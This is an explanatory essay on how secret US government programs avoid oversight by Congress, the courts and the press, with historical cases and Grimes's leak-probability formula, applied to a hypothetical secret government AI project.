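In the United States, Congress has written into law the practice of briefing a few leaders. A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The President must approve each one in writing and tell the two intelligence committees, normally before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he may tell only eight people: the top two members of each intelligence committee and the two party leaders in each chamber. Since 2010, when he limits a briefing this way, he has had to give the other committee members a general description. After 180 days, he must either give those members access to the details or explain to the eight why he is still withholding them.

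The law also lets a President give the committees no advance notice, but the President must then inform them "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress did not define. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of them that November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed the sales.

The Pentagon reports its "waived" special access programs to a different group of eight, the senior members of the defense committees. Which members learned about a secret AI project might therefore depend on whether the CIA or the Pentagon ran it.

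These briefings usually exclude staff, and members are expected not to discuss them with anyone. In July 2003 Vice President Cheney briefed a few leaders on a program under which the National Security Agency was intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote Cheney a letter by hand that day. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that because he could not consult anyone, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He kept a copy in a safe. The program continued, and the public first read about it in December 2005.

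Rockefeller could have disclosed what he knew in debate, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. Members very rarely do this, because their chamber may discipline them, they may lose their briefings, and some secrets deserve protection. A senator who cannot consult an expert will also find it hard to judge which secrets do.

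Supporters of small briefings argue that large ones leak, and that the eight always include opposition leaders, who have strong reason to object to a scandal. Including those leaders helps guard against a president who spies on his rivals. It is a much weaker safeguard against technical dangers, because eight busy politicians with no engineers would have little chance of noticing that an AI project's safety tests were inadequate.

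### Does a public vote bind a secret program?

Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program that began in 2002, offers a test. It aimed to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns in huge collections of records, possibly including travel bookings, card payments and medical files. The program was not secret, and newspaper stories about it that autumn caused an uproar. The choice of director made the uproar worse, because John Poindexter had been Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair.

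Congress moved quickly to bar the Pentagon, in February 2003, from using the system on Americans without congressional approval. In September it cut off the money, and the office that ran the program closed.

But the same law still allowed spending on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign counterterrorism intelligence, as described in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's most important parts had moved, under new names, to a research group at the National Security Agency's headquarters.

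Congress had written the exception itself, so officials had not defied the vote. The law also limited the surviving tools to operations abroad or against foreigners. But voters who had followed the uproar would reasonably have thought the program had ended. Members could ask to read the annex but could not debate its contents in public, so outsiders had no way to tell whether anyone was following the limits.

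Officials have defied other votes. In 1984 Congress banned US intelligence agencies from supporting the Contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. Reagan's national security staff kept the rebels supplied for about two years with money from foreign governments, private donors and the Iranian arms sales. Congress had cut off US funding, but it did not know about these other sources.

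### When committees do stop programs

Informed legislators have sometimes stopped secret programs, and Angola is the clearest case. In July 1975 President Ford approved CIA aid to two of the factions fighting for control of Angola. A law passed the year before required the CIA to brief several committees, so some senators knew about the operation within weeks. One of them, Dick Clark, traveled to the region in August and came back doubting what the CIA had told him. On 19 December the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the money. The House agreed in January and Ford signed the bill in February, about seven months after he approved the operation.

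Seven months is fast, but it took newspaper reports as well as the briefings. The reports, published a few days before the Senate voted, described the operation in detail. Until then, Clark and his colleagues could complain only to the people running the operation.

Committees can also stop secret plans in private. According to press reports in 1983, the Reagan administration dropped a CIA plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. Outsiders don't normally hear about such successes or about the committees' failures, so the public record probably understates both.

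One failed attempt to end a secret program became public in December 2004, when Rockefeller and another Democratic senator, Ron Wyden, protested against a very expensive program that they were not allowed to name. Rockefeller said the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted two years in a row to end it, but other committees had kept funding it. Reporters soon identified it as a spy satellite designed to be hard to detect, with an expected cost of about $9.5 billion. The program ran until 2007, when the Director of National Intelligence reportedly canceled it.

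## How courts have dealt with secret programs

A congressional committee can look into a secret program whenever its members hear of one, but judges have to wait until someone brings a case. A person who sues over a secret American program usually meets three obstacles. She has to prove that the program affected her personally, which lawyers call standing. She needs evidence, which the government can often withhold under the state secrets privilege. If she wants compensation, she also has to show that Congress allows suits for that kind of harm against the federal government, which is otherwise immune.

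The Oregon branch of a Saudi charity, the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, faced all three. In 2004, Treasury officials investigating it for links to terrorism accidentally gave its lawyers a Top Secret document. The document apparently showed that the National Security Agency had been listening to their calls. An appeals court ruled in 2007 that the document was a state secret, that the charity could not use even its lawyers' memories of it, and that without it the charity could not prove standing. The lawyers started again with public evidence and won in 2010, when a judge awarded two of them $20,400 each. The appeals court reversed that judgment in 2012 because Congress had not waived immunity for their type of claim, and it never ruled on whether the surveillance was legal.

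### Proving that the program affected you

People under secret surveillance can rarely prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a 2008 law that let the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They often called and emailed people abroad who were likely targets. In February 2013 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing to sue because they could only speculate that the government was intercepting their communications.

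The government had assured the justices that other people could still challenge the law, because prosecutors who used evidence from the surveillance had to notify the defendant, who could then object. But prosecutors had not been giving this notice. They began to do so that October, after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents about its surveillance and the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer discovered that defendants were not being notified.

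The standing rule has a sensible purpose, to stop judges from ruling on disputes in which nobody has been harmed. Someone harmed by a public program will usually come forward, but people harmed by a secret one may not know it.

### The widows' accident report

The modern state secrets privilege comes from a lawsuit over a plane crash. On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers who died sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

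The Secretary of the Air Force refused to hand over the accident report because the plane had been on a "highly secret mission", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The trial judge ordered the Air Force to let him read the report so he could decide whether it was privileged. When the Air Force refused again, he treated its negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed.

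The Supreme Court reversed the award by six votes to three. Under its ruling, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim privilege. The judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but even the greatest need cannot overcome the privilege if the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

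The justices wrote that judges must not surrender control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But they accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report, and said that a judge who is satisfied that disclosure would be dangerous should not insist on seeing the evidence, even privately. They thought the widows' need for the report was weak because the Air Force had offered to let their lawyers question the three surviving crew members. The widows settled two months later for $170,000, about 75% of the original award.

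The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born on March 9, 1953*. Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned in 2000 that she could order a copy.

She read findings that were embarrassing to the Air Force. Investigators had concluded that the plane was not safe to fly because nobody had carried out two technical orders, and that this might have made the engine fire worse. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling based on false record*, the families blamed the crash on mistakes by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and said the secret project had nothing to do with it.

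The two sides still disagree about whether the report contained any secrets. The families said it contained none. In a 2006 brief, *Herring v. United States*, Department of Justice lawyers conceded that the report did not describe the equipment in any detail. But it named the electronics squadron running the project and revealed that the work needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or above. The lawyers argued that these details might have led a spy to Project Banshee, an attempt to build a pilotless guided weapon. The families pointed out that newspapers had published some of the details at the time.

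A judge who read the report in 1950 could probably have blacked out the few clues about the mission and given the widows the rest. In a book that the Federation of American Scientists describes, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher similarly argues that the justices could have upheld the award or had a judge read the report in private before deciding.

The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived them. The Supreme Court refused in 2003, and an appeals court refused in 2005. In *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) wrote that the families had to prove deliberate fraud, which they could not do if the Air Force's claim could reasonably be read as truthful. The ruling depended largely on the word "its" in the Secretary's objection to releasing information about "its operation or performance". If "its" meant the bomber rather than the equipment,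 the claim covered an account of engine trouble. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s. Aldisert therefore did not have to decide whether the report had revealed anything about the mission.

### How far the privilege reaches

The government's lawyers later used the ruling in much larger disputes. Fisher (2007) found that they relied mainly on *Reynolds* to resist lawsuits over warrantless wiretapping and the transfer of terrorism suspects to secret detention. One plaintiff was Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had held for months in Afghanistan after mistaking him for someone else. American courts dismissed his case without deciding whether his account was true.

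The privilege can also defeat laws that Congress wrote to make the government disclose information. In 1994 former workers at Area 51, a secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over hazardous waste. They alleged that the government had burned it in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that the fumes had caused breathing trouble, rashes and cancers, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Poisoning case dismissal compelled by state secrets privilege*. Federal law required the Air Force to keep an inventory of such waste and the Environmental Protection Agency to inspect the site, and it entitled the public to see the inventory and the inspection results.

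The Air Force claimed the privilege over almost everything the workers asked for. The trial judge read secret statements in private, which is more than the justices had done in *Reynolds*, and agreed that the workers' need for evidence was compelling. He still ruled for the Air Force, because the workers could not win without showing that the base had hazardous waste, and the government could keep even that fact secret. In *Kasza v. Browner*, Rymer (1998) upheld his ruling and accepted that harmless-looking facts may be pieces of a "mosaic" from which an enemy could work out what a base does. The Supreme Court declined to hear the workers' appeal.

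The workers partly succeeded in a companion suit against the Environmental Protection Agency. After they filed it, inspectors spent three months examining the base and gave their report to Nevada officials with security clearances. The judge also ruled that the waste law had no exception for secrets, so the agency would have to publish the report unless the President exempted the base. President Clinton granted the exemption in 1995.

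Each exemption lasts at most a year, so later presidents had to keep renewing it. President Bush's renewal, *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada* (2002), exempted the base only from rules that would require it to disclose secrets. The rules on handling waste still applied, but the public could not find out whether the base was obeying them.

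Two Supreme Court decisions in March 2022 left the privilege as strong as before. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his torture to Polish prosecutors. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him at a secret prison in Poland. The justices blocked the request anyway, reasoning that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation of the prison's location and could make foreign intelligence services less willing to cooperate. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

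In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California said the FBI had sent a paid informant into their mosques to spy on them because of their religion. They relied on a surveillance law that requires judges to examine secret evidence in private when deciding whether surveillance was lawful. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this law does not displace the state secrets privilege, but it did not decide whether the privilege should end the men's case.

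### Fallout and the sheep

A plaintiff with plenty of evidence may still lose because the government is immune from the suit. Since 1946 the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue the government over the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes "discretionary functions", roughly decisions that involve a policy judgment, even when officials judge badly. People who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear test site had trouble with both evidence and immunity when they sued.

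The Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than 100 bombs in the open air at its Nevada test site between 1951 and 1962. *Bulloch v. United States* (Christensen, 1982) recounts that 11,710 sheep were grazing near the site or under its fallout in the spring of 1953, and that 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died. The agency announced that radiation was not to blame. The owners sued in 1955, and the case went to Christensen, a federal judge in Utah. He found the agency negligent because it had neither warned the herders nor tried to find out where the sheep were. But he ruled for the government in 1956 because its experts insisted that radiation could not have killed the animals. Two of the three veterinarians who had suspected radiation also appeared to have changed their minds.

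In 1979 Congress held hearings on the tests, and previously secret documents came out. The owners went back to court, and in 1982 Christensen decided that government representatives had committed a fraud on his court in the first trial.

Christensen relied partly on the agency's own experiments. Scientists at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes, which gave birth to stunted, weak and stillborn lambs much like those in Utah. The study that the government released mentioned this work only in its references. An Army veterinarian helping with the defense had also sent one of the doubting veterinarians a "model letter" for withdrawing his opinion, and the man signed it with minor changes. When the owners asked whether any investigator disagreed with the official findings, the government replied that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees".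 Christensen thought the people responsible wanted to protect the testing program from court interference, and he found no motive of personal gain.

An appeals court reversed the trial judge in 1985 by five votes to two. In *Bulloch v. United States*, Seth (1985) wrote that the owners had been able to get all the evidence at the first trial and had chosen not to use some of it. He noted that the Utah ewes lacked the thyroid damage that scientists had found at Hanford, and that the witnesses denied anyone had pressured them. The two dissenters replied that the court should consider whether the government had tried to make the evidence harder to find, not whether the owners had been diligent, and that the judge who had heard the witnesses was best placed to decide that.

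The judges disagreed about when the Hanford evidence became public. Seth wrote that the data were available in 1953, while Christensen found that no complete report on the lambs appeared until 1957, after the trial. Secrecy had not left the owners wholly ignorant, since they had the doubting veterinarians' original reports. But the government had a near monopoly on knowledge about radiation, and the owners could not easily tell which of its experts to believe.

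### Policy choices that nobody can sue over

Nearly 1,200 other people sued over some 500 deaths and injuries that they attributed to the fallout. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as samples. In 1984 he decided nine for the plaintiffs and 14 for the government, leaving one open. The failures he identified included a decision not to test milk, which officials had made "in order to avoid arousing public concern". At Windscale, by contrast, officials had tested milk within days.

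The government won on appeal in 1987. In *Allen v. United States*, Logan (1987) agreed that officials probably could have made better plans for monitoring the fallout and warning people. But making those plans was a discretionary function, and the plaintiffs could not point to a specific safety rule that the staff had broken, so whether the officials had been negligent was irrelevant. A second judge, Monroe McKay, accepted that Supreme Court precedent required this result but complained that the rule that "the king can do no wrong" had survived in all but trivial cases. Another appeals court had already used the discretionary function exception against uranium miners who said that federal agencies never warned them of known dangers, according to *Begay v. United States* (1985), a summary in the environmental law journal ELR.

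The exception protects public programs as well as secret ones, so secrecy does not cause this obstacle. It would probably also protect many decisions in a government AI project. For example, how much testing to do before training a larger model looks like a policy judgment unless a law or regulation sets a minimum. But officials cannot defend every mistake as a policy choice. In 1992 Norris, writing for an appeals court, let 220 workers from the Nevada site go ahead with their claims despite the government's immunity defense, without deciding whether anyone had been negligent.

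Congress eventually compensated victims whom the courts had not. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of October 1990, it apologized to them and offered $50,000 to downwind residents who had developed certain cancers and $100,000 to sick uranium miners. Applicants had to show where they had lived or worked, but did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness. According to the Deseret News' *Justice Still Eludes Sheep Ranchers* (1990), the sheep owners got nothing because a House committee removed their share from the bill, and the bill's sponsor said that Congress simply did not want to deal with the sheep.

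The program had paid out about $2.6 billion by the time it lapsed in 2024. Congress renewed it in July 2025 and raised the payment for downwind residents to $100,000. It also extended the program to more places, including New Mexico, where the Manhattan Project had tested the first atomic bomb 80 years earlier. The money can still help people with cancer, but it came decades too late to prevent their exposure. Open-air testing in Nevada ended in 1962, and a treaty with the Soviet Union, not a court order, banned it the next year.

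### A court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews secret surveillance without needing a plaintiff. Congress created it in 1978 to decide whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. Its 11 judges also serve on ordinary federal courts. They normally hear only from government lawyers, and the target does not know the case exists.

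Police also apply for ordinary search warrants without telling the suspect. But a suspect who faces trial can usually read the officer's sworn statement and challenge it. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn of it, and the few whom the government prosecutes have almost no chance of seeing the application. The judges therefore depend on the government to tell them about any weaknesses in its case.

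From 1979 to 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. That figure understates the court's scrutiny, because the government often revises an application when a judge objects. The presiding judge reported that about 24% of the applications over three months in 2013 had changed substantially after the court's questions.

The court has also ruled against a major program. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the National Security Agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year and that part of its procedure was unconstitutional. The agency changed its methods within weeks. But Bates learned of the problem only because the government told him, and he complained that the government had now admitted to substantially misdescribing a major program three times in less than three years. The public could not read his ruling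 until 2013.

The court can also miss errors that the government does not admit. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. A different judge had approved each application. Since 2015 the court has been able to call on independent lawyers to argue against the government on important legal questions, but they seldom take part in applications about individuals.

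### When judges have stepped in

Other plaintiffs have done better in the ordinary courts, so the second step of the argument is too strong if it means that secret programs always escape judges. Those who succeeded usually relied on evidence that others had already made public.

Sometimes the government supplied the proof of secret surveillance. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the President needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups that he considers a threat. In that case, prosecutors had charged a man with bombing a CIA office in Michigan, and the attorney general admitted that agents had overheard him on a wiretap. As the Court had noted in *Reynolds*, the government cannot prosecute someone while withholding evidence that might help his defense. It must disclose the evidence or drop the prosecution, a choice it does not face when someone sues it for damages.

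In other cases the proof came from Congress. A 2014 Senate report on CIA torture named 39 prisoners whom the agency had subjected to its harshest methods. Two of those prisoners and the family of a third sued the psychologists who had designed the methods, the same contractors whose testimony the justices later blocked in *Zubaydah*. This time the government did not use the privilege to end the case, and the psychologists settled in 2017. El-Masri, who had sued over similar treatment a decade earlier, had no such report to rely on. Leaks can also provide proof, as they did for the people who challenged the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records.

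A few plaintiffs could sue without a disclosure because the harm to them was obvious. In January 2005, police at San Francisco's airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because her name was on the secret no-fly list. She sued the next year, and the government invoked the state secrets privilege. After a trial held partly behind closed doors, a judge ruled in 2014 that she had never been a threat. She learned only then that she had been listed because an FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly.

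## How secret programs hold off the press and keep insiders silent

Lawsuits and hearings about secret programs often start with a newspaper story, so officials have good reason to keep their programs out of the press. The US government has asked editors not to publish and has sometimes gone to court to stop them, but it relies mostly on insiders staying silent.

### Censorship by request

During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship gave newspapers and broadcasters a list of subjects to avoid. The system was voluntary. An editor who broke the rules faced a stern rebuke but no fine (Wellerstein 2013, *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*).

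Asking the press to stay silent was an awkward way to protect the atomic bomb, because every editor asked not to mention uranium would learn that it mattered. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, General Groves and the Army's intelligence chief feared that such a request would do more harm than good, until a former newspaper editor at the Office of Censorship persuaded them otherwise. On 28 June 1943, the office asked the press not to mention atomic energy, heavy water, cyclotrons or a number of chemical elements. The project's own censors eventually checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

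Newspapers near the big plants could print some local news, because complete silence would have looked strange while the Army was moving families off their land. The officer in charge at Hanford promised editors he would tell them when they could publish the story. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him saying he kept his promise on the day of the first bomb.

Some stories got through anyway. In late 1943 several Tennessee newspapers quoted an official who said that a plant in the state was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. The censors had the article withdrawn before it spread far. Wellerstein considers a column in the *Cleveland Press* the worst breach. Its author, John Raper, had vacationed in New Mexico in early 1944 and wrote about a guarded "mystery city" run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, where people heard tremendous explosions. One of his guesses was that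 the city was working on a beam that could stop aircraft engines. The Office of Censorship kept *Time* magazine from following up. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea after learning that he was in his sixties.

The head of the office later called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts this with Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. Both could be right, since officials and reporters can know a secret for years without voters learning of it if nobody prints it.

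American editors cooperated because they wanted to win the war. Later editors have been less willing to cooperate, but government requests still sometimes work. The *New York Times* held its story about warrantless wiretapping for about a year after officials asked it to, and Britain still has a committee that sends editors non-binding notices about military and intelligence secrets. A government racing China to build AGI could make a similar appeal, and some editors would probably agree.

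### Court orders against publication

When editors refuse, the government can ask a judge to forbid publication. The *New York Times* began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers on 13 June 1971, using a copy from Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who had worked on them. Two days later the Nixon administration won a temporary order stopping the newspaper from publishing more. Ellsberg then gave copies to the *Washington Post* and other newspapers, which began publishing their own stories. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified stopping the newspapers.

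American judges have since been very reluctant to block publication. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), courts presume that an order to block it is unconstitutional unless the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

The government came closer to meeting that standard in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. But the Atomic Energy Act makes such information secret no matter who produces it, and lets the government ask a court to block its disclosure. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be worse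 than wrongly restricting free speech.

The order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter from another amateur researcher describing much the same design, so the government dropped the case and *The Progressive* printed the article. No higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI research and see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying it. They expect such a law to face the same constitutional objection, so the government might have to convince a judge that AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend is an immediate and irreparable threat. A judge who believed this might block publication of instructions for building a dangerous system. But an article warning about a flaw in the government's own system might contain some of the same technical details, so it might be blocked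 too.

Court orders have been a weak tool overall. In both cases another publication printed the material while the order was in force. The government also has to know that an article is coming before it can seek an order, and by then a reporter already has the secret.

### Prosecuting the source

The law is much harder on the people who supply secrets. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defense information to someone not entitled to have it, if the source has reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each offense carries up to ten years in prison.

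American courts do not let a source defend against this charge by proving that the public needed to know, even if the source exposed a crime. Judges have also generally kept jurors from hearing about motives. When Ellsberg's lawyer asked him at his 1973 trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge ruled the question irrelevant. Ellsberg went free only because the judge threw out the case over government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Canada allows a limited public-interest defense.

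Prosecutors rarely used the Espionage Act against press sources before 2009. The Obama administration then brought more such cases than all earlier administrations combined. In 2018, Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending a news website one classified report about Russian interference in the 2016 election.

The government can also punish insiders financially. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review his employment agreement required. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from it.

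The legal position of publishers themselves remains unclear. In 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. Because of the plea bargain, no appeals court decided whether the Constitution protects a publisher who obtains and discloses such information.

### Insiders who know very little

Insiders who are willing to talk may not know much. Groves called the division of knowledge into compartments "the very heart of security". His rules organized workers into small teams that could not discuss their work with others. His staff split up plant blueprints so that no single reader could learn much about the whole project, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At the plant that enriched uranium with electromagnets, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of what they were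 making, so a reporter who interviewed a dozen of them might still have been misled.

Compartments also hide mistakes from the people making them. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers in Tennessee were storing uranium without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The Army had not told them what the material was for. Los Alamos discovered the danger and sent Feynman to explain it. After the war, the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that compartments had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Others who had disliked the rules conceded that the rules were probably necessary.

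An AI project could divide knowledge in a similar way. The engineers training a model might never see the results of its safety tests, and the testers might not know that managers had already decided to use it. Neither group would then know enough to tell a reporter, or even an inspector, that anything was wrong.

### Asking for the records

Reporters can also request documents without finding a source. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies 20 working days to answer. It exempts properly classified records and records that another law keeps secret, such as nuclear Restricted Data. Another of its nine exemptions protects companies' trade secrets, and it could matter a good deal if private firms did much of an AI project's work.

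An agency may even refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to suppress the story, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that they existed. This reply helps protect deep secrets, because an ordinary refusal would confirm that the records exist.

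FOIA requests that don't involve secrets are slow too. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who handles FOIA cases for journalists, reports in *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025 and that the backlog was the largest ever. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. He adds that many reporters no longer use the law for anything with a shorter deadline than a book.

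The Information Security Oversight Office found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it examined in fiscal year 2024. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure does not show that a third of secrets are needless. Harper, who writes about secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, nevertheless presents it as the error rate for classification decisions. Harper also notes that the government's appeals panel upheld agencies' secrecy claims for only seven of the 33 documents it reviewed. This is better evidence of excessive secrecy, though people probably appeal mainly when they think they have a good case.

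### Reporting through official channels

A cleared employee who finds wrongdoing can lawfully report it to the inspector general, the agency's internal investigator. Under a 1998 law for the intelligence agencies, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint about an "urgent concern" is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Employees may also go to the committees directly, but they must first notify the agency and follow its instructions on handling secrets.

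The channel had a serious test in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained on 12 August that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general told the committees that it existed. It became public on 26 September, about six weeks after the filing, which is very fast for a secret of this kind. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Congress later gave the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

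The law forbids agencies to retaliate against whistleblowers, including by revoking their clearances. But intelligence employees must generally pursue retaliation complaints inside the executive branch, and since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have mostly declined to review clearance decisions. Losing a clearance can end a career in secret work. Inspectors general are vulnerable too. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

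None of this protects someone who gives secrets to a reporter. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, told congressional staff and Pentagon investigators about waste in a large surveillance project. He later spoke to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun* but maintained that he gave her nothing classified. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, half of them under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career.

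Worries about AI safety might not fit the official channel well. The 1998 law covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress, but it excludes differences of opinion about policy. An engineer who reported that managers had falsified a safety test would have a strong case, but a complaint that the tests were too easy might count as a difference of opinion.

### Estimating how long a secret will last

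Many people assume that a large secret program will leak sooner or later. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how soon, mainly to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. He assumes that a single leak from any insider exposes the secret. With a constant number of insiders, his formula is:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

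Here L(t) is the probability that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of insiders, and p is the chance that a given insider exposes it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which Grimes treats as a steady rate of exposure.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals: the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, the FBI's misleading forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated p from that. The surveillance case gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million, and the Tuskegee figure was almost the same. The FBI case gave 245 in a million, roughly 60 times as high. He used the lowest value to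 be generous to the people keeping the secret.

The Manhattan Project provides two plausible values for N. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) puts its peak workforce at 125,310, with at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos. The table applies the formula to both values over three years, and to a project of 200 people.

| Number of insiders | Chance of exposure in three years, p = 4 in a million | Chance of exposure in three years, p = 245 in a million |
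|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 69% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 69% |
| 200 | 0.24% | 13% |

At the lower value of p, a secret known to 2,000 people would almost certainly last three years, but at the higher value it would probably come out within that time.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula failed when the number of insiders changed over time. Some of the paper's curves showed the chance of exposure falling as insiders died, which would mean an exposed secret could become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. The correction doesn't affect projects with a constant number of insiders, so the figures in the table don't change.

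Even then, Grimes makes a smaller mistake by using the chance of at least one leak in a year where he should use the expected number of leaks. This hardly matters for a small project, but if each of 125,000 insiders has an independent chance of leaking every year, the correction would raise the 69% to about 78%.

The objections to the data are more serious. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complains that Grimes had only three cases and guessed how many people were involved in each. For the surveillance program, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, including janitors and others unlikely to have known about it. Counting too many people makes them look better at keeping secrets than they are. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, and leaving out the ones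 that never did makes people look worse at keeping secrets. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his cautious assumptions outweighed it. Nobody can check whether he is right, because nobody knows how many secrets remain hidden.

The formula is therefore best used to understand why numbers matter, not to make forecasts. It suggests that dividing a project into compartments is a powerful way to keep a secret, because only people who understand the secret should count as insiders. Most of the Manhattan Project's 125,000 workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so 2,000 is probably a better value for N than 125,000.

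### Leaks that never reach voters

The formula also leaves out who receives a leak. Investigators found about 100 instances of espionage in the Manhattan Project, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, and the most serious spying was for the Soviet Union. At Los Alamos, the Soviet sources included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant. The project's security officers did not discover the spying there until after the war.

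The secret had failed by Grimes's definition, but American voters still did not know about the bomb project. Soviet intelligence was receiving reports on it well before Truman got his first full briefing. Stalin already knew about it when Truman hinted to him in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon. The American public found out on 6 August, after the destruction of Hiroshima.

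Spies want to keep their access, so they have no reason to tell newspapers what they learn. A secret AI project could lose its most valuable technology to a rival government without anyone warning the public about the project's dangers. It might even respond to the theft by further restricting what each employee can see, which would leave honest employees with less to report.

### If AI agents replace cleared staff

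AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could greatly reduce the number of people who know a secret. If 200 people supervised agents doing work that once took 2,000, the chance of exposure over three years would fall from 2.4% to 0.24%, using the lower value of p.

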